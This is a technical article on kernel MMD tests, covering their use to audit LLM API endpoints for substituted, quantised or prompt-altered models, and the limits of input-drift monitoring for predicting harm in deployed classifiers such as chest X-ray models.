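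The kernel exp(−H/τ), where H is the share of positions at which two texts differ, avoids this problem. *Zero Flux* (2026) uses an average of such kernels with five values of τ. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the kernel is a product over positions. Expanding the product gives terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of positions, and the kernel is characteristic for texts of a fixed length. With τ = 0.5, the squared MMD in the city example is 0.10. But for 50-token texts and τ = 1, a match at a particular pair of positions has only about 2% of the weight of a match at a single position, so differences in how tokens combine may still take many samples to detect.

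### Why it works with few samples

The exact-match kernel gives no information when completions never repeat. Suppose two completions agree at each of 50 positions with probability 0.2, independently. They match at ten positions on average, but the chance that they match at all 50 is about 10⁻³⁵. The exact-match estimate is then zero for almost any pair of models, while the Hamming kernel compares every pair of completions at 50 positions.

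The changes that matter in practice also tend to alter token frequencies. At the first position, the Hamming kernel directly compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token. If those differ, the texts usually continue differently too, which changes the frequencies at later positions. A real change would be completely undetectable only if it left the frequencies the same at every position for every prompt.

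The Hamming test detected 4-bit quantisation of Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, in 93% of trials, while the exact-match test detected it in 5%. A test using a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, detected it in only 15%, probably because the kernel's bandwidth was too small. The kernel is exp(−distance), so two texts 30 edits apart have a similarity of about 10⁻¹³, which makes the test behave almost like exact matching.

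### Power against known changes

In the main experiment by Gao and colleagues, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the simulated changes, with 10 completions per prompt. The table shows how much power varied between models. A watermark is a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets the provider recognise its own text.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
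| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

False alarm rates were between 4% and 7%, so a power of 0.06 or 0.08 means that the test detected practically nothing.

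The test detected additional training of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected an incorrect temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choices are. It also detected every replacement by an unrelated model. When one Llama model replaced another, the test detected the change between 53% and 100% of the time, depending on the models.

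Power to distinguish 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit ones was low and rose slowly with more data, while the other tests eventually reached full power. This may be a real case where the outputs differ mostly in how tokens combine.

Detection also depends on the prompts. The Hamming test detected 8-bit quantisation of Llama-3 8B in every trial with French or Spanish prompts, but in only 11% of trials with English prompts.

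### An audit of 31 services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one Llama model offered by one company. The endpoints covered nine companies and four models. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate and raised an alarm only if the test rejected both. They used a 1% false alarm rate, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected.

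Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights for that model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Even the most expensive set of prompts cost less than a dollar to run.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because two choices reduced the test's power. The audit compared texts character by character, since services often return characters instead of tokens, and it allowed two legitimate versions. The same procedure never rejected a known 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, and rejected one of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. It rejected watermarked versions between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, and always rejected 4-bit versions. The 20 endpoints that passed were therefore probably not using that form of 4-bit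 quantisation, but some could have used 8-bit weights or a watermark.

More data would make changes easier to detect. When Llama-3 8B was tested character by character against a single reference, going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt raised the share of tests that detected 8-bit weights from 30% to 96%.

### Objections from 2025

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the Hamming test on 8-bit versions of several models. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to the 5% false alarm rate. But in the 8-bit column above, only two of the six smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, have a power below 0.2, and Llama-3 8B reaches 0.79. As an alternative to MMD, Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers on 10,000 completions per version, but these distinguished quantised models from the originals with an accuracy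 of 49% to 52%, no better than guessing. They also show that a provider trying to deceive an auditor can make text-only tests fail.

Their other objection is that installations of the same model produce different outputs even when the providers are honest. They sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, asking for the most probable token at each step. The outputs never matched exactly. They also mention large MMDs for reputable providers, naming Together AI, but that example is weak because all four Together AI endpoints passed the 2024 audit.

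### How honest installations come to differ

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It kept the weights, hardware and decoding settings fixed and changed only the inference software, the program that runs the model. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, the score on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. Most gaps were much smaller.

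Pape and colleagues traced the differences to the programs' default rules for adjusting token probabilities and to the order in which the programs add numbers, which affects rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then diverges.

These causes should affect an MMD test differently. If the model always takes the most probable token, a tiny change in probability can turn into a different text. If it samples tokens at random, the same change barely alters the distribution of texts, and a test with 250 completions would rarely detect it. Exact-match comparisons therefore overstate how much these tiny changes affect an MMD test. However, a different default rule or a hidden instruction can shift the whole distribution.

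In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took five models and, without changing their weights, added a hidden system prompt, an instruction that the provider places before the user's request. The Hamming test detected a difference in three models when the prompt was a single space, three when it was "You are a helpful assistant." and four when it was a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The test is probably this sensitive partly because it compares answers position by position, so one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word.

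Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false positives because the model had not been substituted. But the test may have worked correctly, since a different system prompt can change the distribution of the text. The same ambiguity affects real audits. The Hamming test rejected eight of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the auditors had sent, which suggests a hidden prompt. Nobody outside the companies knows which endpoints, if any, were running another model.

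*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats an MMD difference as a sign that a service does not reproduce the official one, but not as evidence of the cause. The paper also audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers with a separate method that matches answers to the known response patterns of particular models, and 11 failed. It calls a claim deceptive only when the answers match a specific other model, and even then it treats the match as support rather than proof.

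### Allowing for every legitimate setting

An auditor can allow for more than two legitimate versions of a model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated texts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, numerical precisions, penalties for repeating words and default system prompts. They set the threshold high enough to accept all of them.

With that threshold, the Hamming test almost never raised a false alarm on real services. But it had zero power when a tenth of 200 responses came from another model, as might happen if a busy service reroutes some requests. This is unsurprising because replacing a tenth of the data produces only a hundredth of the squared MMD that replacing all of it would, while the threshold has to exceed the effect of every permitted setting.

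Mei and colleagues' own method uses the model's weights to calculate how surprising each response is. After adjusting for one overall temperature, it counts the responses that remain very surprising. In the same setting, it detected the main replacement 33% of the time for one model and 89% for another. On 26 endpoints they classed as honest based on documentation and a short probe, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The results also depend on the list of permitted settings. When they left out the repetition penalties, the method flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

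### Verification with a shared random seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) checks individual tokens instead of comparing distributions. A common way to sample a token is to choose the one with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number. The seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator, determines every gᵢ. An auditor who has the weights, the seed and the sampling procedure can therefore recalculate which token the service should have chosen.

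The score for each token is the auditor's largest total minus the total for the token the service returned. It is zero if the service returned the token with the largest total, which happened for over 98% of tokens when the service was honest. If rounding reversed the order of two nearly equal totals, the score is tiny. A wrong model produces larger scores, and the auditor averages the scores over many tokens.

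This method separated 4-bit quantised models from unmodified ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The Hamming test's usual sample contains up to 12,500 tokens from the service and as many from the reference. The experiments used different models and measures of success, so the ratio of token counts is only a rough guide. This method needs fewer tokens because sharing the seed removes nearly all the chance variation between samples from the same model, whereas MMD has to detect a change on top of that variation.

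The seed method requires the model's weights and, unless the model always takes the most probable token, the provider's cooperation. MMD requires only text, so a customer can use it to compare a reseller with the official service even if the weights are secret.

It also doesn't determine which differences are acceptable. For one of the three models, an ordinary installation with different inference software deviated about as much as one that deliberately stored the model's working memory at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues left the ordinary installation out of their main set of honest examples and say that users have to decide whether to accept such differences.

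### Comparing something narrower than text

Other audits from 2026 compare a narrower kind of output so that irrelevant changes in wording don't affect the result. Wang and colleagues give the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. They collect 50 choices in each of 20 situations and run an MMD permutation test with the exact-match kernel. This kernel is characteristic, and it works well here because there are so few possible answers that exact matches are common. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and found a difference in only one of the 15 cases with an added system prompt. It accepted seven of the nine OpenRouter endpoints. The test would miss any change that affects the text but not the choice of tool.

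*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers. For these answers, the Hamming and exact-match kernels are the same, so the problem with combinations of tokens does not arise. The paper calibrates with many models instead of one reference installation, so the same data can also suggest which family an unknown model belongs to.

Quantisation can still be hard to detect when outputs are narrower. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that success depended on both the questions and the model. It also compared two independent runs of the same 16-bit model, a control that any auditor with the weights can copy. Before accusing anyone, an auditor could run this control on different inference software, with and without a system prompt, to see how much the outputs of honest installations can differ.

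## What a detected shift says about a model's errors

A change in a model's inputs can raise its error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, and an MMD alarm on the inputs doesn't show which has happened. Under certain assumptions, the MMD limits how much the model's average loss can change, but in practice those assumptions are hard to check and often fail.

### A limit on the change in average loss

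Let g(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. With zero-one loss, which counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, g(x) is the probability of an error on x. Suppose that g lies in the RKHS with norm at most B, and that each input has the same label probabilities in deployment as in the reference data. The average loss is then E_P g under P and E_Q g under Q, and

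|E_Q g − E_P g| = |⟨g, μ_Q − μ_P⟩| ≤ B · MMD(P, Q)

The equality uses the mean embeddings, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Staib and Jegelka (2019) use the same argument in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* to bound a model's loss on every distribution within a given MMD of its training data.

Adding a constant to g raises both averages equally, so the bound still holds if B is the norm of g minus a constant.

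In the running example, P is N(0, 1), Q is N(0.5, 1) and the MMD is 0.217 with η = 1. Suppose a model has an expected loss of 0.05 for most inputs and a weak region centred on c, so that g(x) = 0.05 + 0.3 · exp(−(x − c)²/2). The second term is 0.3 times a kernel function, so B = 0.3 and the average loss can change by at most 0.065. The actual change depends on c.

| Centre of weak region | Average loss under P | Average loss under Q | Change |
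|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.171 | +0.043 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.128 | 0.094 | −0.034 |

The MMD, the bound and the chance of an alarm are the same in all three rows. In *Dynamic TMoE*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the bound for a forecasting system that adds components after an MMD alarm. They argue that the bound justifies the alarm because a larger MMD raises the upper limit on the loss, but the table shows that the loss itself can fall while its upper limit rises.

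The bound is more useful for ruling out a large change in loss, which a small MMD does if B is known, but this takes a lot of data. If B = 1, showing that the average loss has changed by less than 0.01 requires an MMD below 0.01, and the general error bound on the estimate doesn't fall to that level until each sample has about 149,000 points.

### Why the assumptions are hard to meet

B depends on the model's loss at every possible input, including unlabelled ones. Labelled data can give a lower limit on B but not an upper one, because the loss may vary sharply between the labelled points. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm grows quickly as a weak region narrows. If the weak region in the example had a width of 0.75 instead of 1, B would be 26% larger. At widths of 0.707 or less, g minus a constant is no longer in the RKHS.

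Squared error has a related problem because a model can lie in an RKHS while its loss does not, as Staib and Jegelka point out. They prove that, for a Gaussian kernel, if the model and the true function both lie in the RKHS with bandwidth η, their squared difference lies in the RKHS with bandwidth η/√2. The MMD in the bound must then use the narrower kernel.

Zero-one loss usually lies outside the RKHS. A bounded continuous kernel generates only continuous functions, but the probability of an error jumps at the classifier's decision boundary unless both labels are equally likely there. A continuous loss may also lie outside the RKHS, since *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces Cannot Contain all Continuous Functions* (2020) proves that no RKHS on an uncountable compact metric space contains every continuous function on that space.

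For a continuous loss g, a universal kernel can still give a bound. If a function f in the RKHS stays within ε of g everywhere, the average loss changes by at most 2ε + ‖f‖ · MMD. This bound is uninformative for a zero-one loss that jumps from 0 to 1. Any continuous function is off by at least 1/2 somewhere near the jump, so 2ε is at least 1, and the average zero-one loss can't change by more than 1.

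The bound also fails under concept shift. Let g_P and g_Q be the expected losses before and after the relation between inputs and labels changes. Then

E_Q g_Q − E_P g_P = (E_Q g_P − E_P g_P) + E_Q(g_Q − g_P)

MMD limits only the first bracket. If every label in a two-class problem flips, a classifier's error rate can go from 5% to 95% while the MMD stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is fixed, but their description of the forecasting problem assumes that it changes over time.

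*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers bounds that allow for such a change. These bounds add the lowest combined error that any single model in the chosen class can achieve on both distributions. Estimating that term requires labels from deployment.

A team can use MMD on a network's features to draw conclusions about the model's loss only if the expected loss for each feature value stays the same. This condition can fail even if the label probabilities for every raw input are unchanged. For example, if easy and hard images have the same features, a larger share of hard images increases the loss without changing the MMD.

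### A small distance with serious harm

If a share ε of the deployment data comes from a new group, the mixture formula gives an MMD of ε times the distance between that group and P. For a nonnegative kernel bounded by K, that distance is at most √(2K), so the MMD is at most ε√(2K). For ε = 0.01 and K = 1, this bound is about 0.014.

With m points per sample, the distribution-free threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 4.88/√m, which falls below 0.014 only at about 119,000 points per sample. A permutation test needs fewer points. If the reference data follow N(0, 1), η = 1 and the new group has the same spread but lies far from the reference data, the MMD is about 0.011. The permutation test detects this shift roughly half the time with 13,000 points per sample. With 1,000, it raises an alarm hardly more often than it would without a shift.

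If the model was always right before and is always wrong on the new group, its average loss rises by only 0.01. But a service with a million requests a day would then make 10,000 errors a day, all affecting that group.

Changes in the size of a large group are much easier to detect. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) used handwritten digits, some of them partly covered by rectangles that made them harder to classify. When the share of covered digits rose from half to all, an MMD test with a learned kernel and a classifier test both detected the shift reliably with 100 images or more. A rise from 50% to 51% would produce an MMD only a fiftieth as large.

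### Three questions about two chest X-ray classifiers

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the monitored data have changed (detectability), whether the change affects the model's outputs (task relevance), and whether those outputs get worse by a stated measure (harm).

Researchers took two public classifiers with the same network design, one trained on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They applied both to images from a third collection and scored five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They then altered the images in ten ways, such as blurring them, rotating them or changing their brightness. They used three strengths of each alteration, which gave 30 conditions.

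For each condition, they compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones, using MMD with random Fourier features and a permutation test with 999 reshuffles. One version of the test used the network's internal features, reduced from 1,024 numbers to 64 principal components. The other used the logits for the five findings.

To separate whether a shift can be detected from whether it matters, Badea and colleagues also changed the features in a way that could not affect the outputs. The last layer of each network computes its logits as Wh + b, where h is the list of 1,024 features, and the matrix W and vector b are fixed. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h leaves every logit unchanged. Many vectors δ meet this condition because W has only 18 rows. They added such a vector to the features of every image, at three sizes for each classifier, and all 18 outputs stayed the same up to rounding error.

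The feature test detected a shift in all six cases, and the logit test in none. The MMD values on features were within the range that the image alterations produced, so the changes were not unusually large. The features really had changed, but a change that leaves every output the same cannot cause new errors.

On altered images, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false alarm rates between 3% and 7%. In the typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five logits.

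### Which signals predicted harm

Badea and colleagues measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). To see which signals could predict this harm, they fitted a linear relation between each signal and the harm, using one classifier and nine of the ten kinds of alteration. They then used each relation to predict how much the tenth kind would harm the other classifier.

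The table divides each signal's prediction error by the error from always predicting the average harm in the fitting data, so values below 1 mean the signal helped. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

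| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean features | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Difference in mean logits | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on logits | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Difference in mean probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

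The difference in mean probabilities predicted the Brier score best, with an average error of 0.0068 compared with 0.0148 for the baseline. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only three signals beat both that baseline and a second one based on the strength of the alteration: the difference in mean probabilities, the difference in mean logits, and MMD on probabilities. Part of the advantage arises because the Brier score also depends on the predicted probabilities.

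MMD on features was the best predictor for AUC and the F1 score, and the difference in mean probabilities did worse than using no signal. One likely reason for the AUC result is that AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so if all probabilities rise without changing the ranking, their mean changes but AUC stays the same.

Of the nine signals in the study, only MMD on logits and MMD on probabilities improved on the baseline for every measure of harm, including log loss, though neither ever ranked first. Badea and colleagues planned significance tests only for the Brier score, so the rankings on the other measures are weaker evidence.

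Not every shift was harmful by every measure. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and condition.

Both classifiers also had AUCs below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance (0.733 and 0.714). The researchers repeated the experiment with two other networks that met the minimum. The feature test again detected all six changes that left the outputs intact, and the logit test detected none. When the researchers instead added a constant to the logits, the logit test detected all four of the larger changes, while the feature test detected none of the six. Monitoring features can therefore miss changes that affect the outputs.

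All the shifts were artificial, so the rankings may differ for real changes in a hospital. The result for changes that don't affect the model's outputs is more general because it follows from the algebra of the last layer.

A model's performance can worsen even when its outputs stay the same. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) splits the change in a fixed model's loss as its inputs drift into two parts. One part comes from changes in the model's output. It disappears when the inputs move in a direction to which the model doesn't respond, so the same drift can harm one model and not another. The other part comes from differences in label probabilities between the old and new inputs. If a model keeps predicting a 90% chance of recovery while patients arrive whose true chance is 60%, its predictions become much worse.

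### Tracking the loss with some labels

The most direct alternative to monitoring inputs is to label some deployment data and track the loss. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) computes a lower limit on the average loss in deployment that remains valid however often the team checks it. The method raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original loss plus a tolerance. It ignores harmless shifts and also detects changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

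Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. In their experiments, each time step had one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model guesses the labels, and in its basic form the estimate has two parts:

1. The average loss on the unlabelled examples, using the guessed labels.
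2. A correction from the labelled examples, equal to the average loss with the true labels minus the average loss with the guessed ones.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, no matter how poor the guesses are. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, as long as the labelled examples are a random sample of the deployment data.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using only the labelled examples. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 using only the labelled examples. The method's alarms were only modestly earlier, and the experiments allowed a false alarm probability of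 up to 25%.

Both methods track the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent problem. Suppose a model works well for a year, its loss then rises by 0.10, and the tolerance is 0.05. The average doesn't exceed the tolerance until another year has passed. A team can avoid this by restarting the monitor regularly and dividing the permitted false alarm probability between the periods.

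Labels may also arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors on the classifier's inputs gave no reliable signal of the decline. With immediate labels, a detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps later, at about 1.7 days per step.

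### Estimating performance without labels

A well-calibrated classifier is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that calibration breaks down under severe drift. Another approach, watching for disagreement between several models, misses cases where they all get worse in the same way.

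*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, and raises an alarm when the estimates indicate a significant increase. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without deployment labels rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on the X-rays, but their error model explained less than 10% of the variation in errors, so this was not a fair test.

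The estimate also depends on what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the current data, which assumes that the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes has not changed. Optimal transport matches current cases to reference cases and copies the reference labels, which assumes that only how the inputs are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score.

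| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data fault recorded no activity for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was correct. When both causes were present, assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate than either method.

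Some systems can measure their errors directly without human labels. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) monitor a network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. Transmitters regularly send known pilot signals, so the monitor can hide some of them and check how well the network reconstructs them. In simulations, they counted a window as harmful if the squared error was at least 1.5 times its usual value, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

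| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in the network's activations | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in its inputs | 38% | 31% |

Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor's rates to 96% and 8%. But it raised the two drift monitors' alarm rates in harmless windows to 60% and 53%, because more data also make harmless changes easier to detect.

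Squared error was the wrong measure for choosing between the network and a classical method. When Darabi and colleagues used it this way in a test with changing channels, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed, compared with 16% to 17% when they used the classical method alone.

### Measuring poorly covered inputs

A model can also be unreliable on rare inputs without any shift. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) divides possible inputs into states, such as combinations of activity, sensor position and movement intensity for a wearable device. The blind-spot mass is the probability that a new input falls in a state with fewer than τ examples in the available data.

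For τ = 1, this is the probability that a new input falls in a state the data don't contain. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of states that occur exactly once by the total number of examples. If 300 states occur exactly once in 10,000 examples, about 3% of new inputs will fall in unseen states. A model that is 98% accurate on covered states and 60% accurate on unseen ones then has an overall accuracy of 0.97 · 0.98 + 0.03 · 0.60, or about 96.9%.

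MMD cannot detect this weakness when the deployment data follow the same distribution as the reference data, including the same rare states. Calculating the blind-spot mass requires no deployment data, but someone has to define the states. In Pal and colleagues' study, dividing one set of movement recordings into 78 states instead of 14 raised the blind-spot mass. With even finer divisions, they found that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The result therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the data. A large blind-spot mass also doesn't show that the model fails on those states, since the model may generalise well to them.

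### What to do after an MMD alarm

An MMD alarm on its own justifies investigating the data. The team can check for new devices, preprocessing changes and data pipeline faults, and use the witness function to find which inputs have become more common. Badea and colleagues recommend human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model only when outputs or labels provide further evidence, or when a rule agreed in advance requires it.

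Retraining immediately can make matters worse. If a broken pipeline has recorded active customers as inactive, a model retrained on those records may perform poorly once someone repairs the pipeline.

Labelling a random sample of recent cases is often the quickest way to check for harm. Suppose the model's usual error rate is 5% and the team wants to know whether it has doubled. In 200 labelled cases, the team should expect about 10 errors if the rate is unchanged and 20 if it has doubled. If the team treats 16 or more errors as evidence of harm, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 86% chance of detecting the doubling.

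The team can also label some of the inputs with the most negative witness values to see whether the model fails on a new group. It should keep these inputs separate from the random sample, because they don't represent the deployment data as a whole. The team should keep labelling a few random cases even without an MMD alarm, since concept shift may never trigger one.
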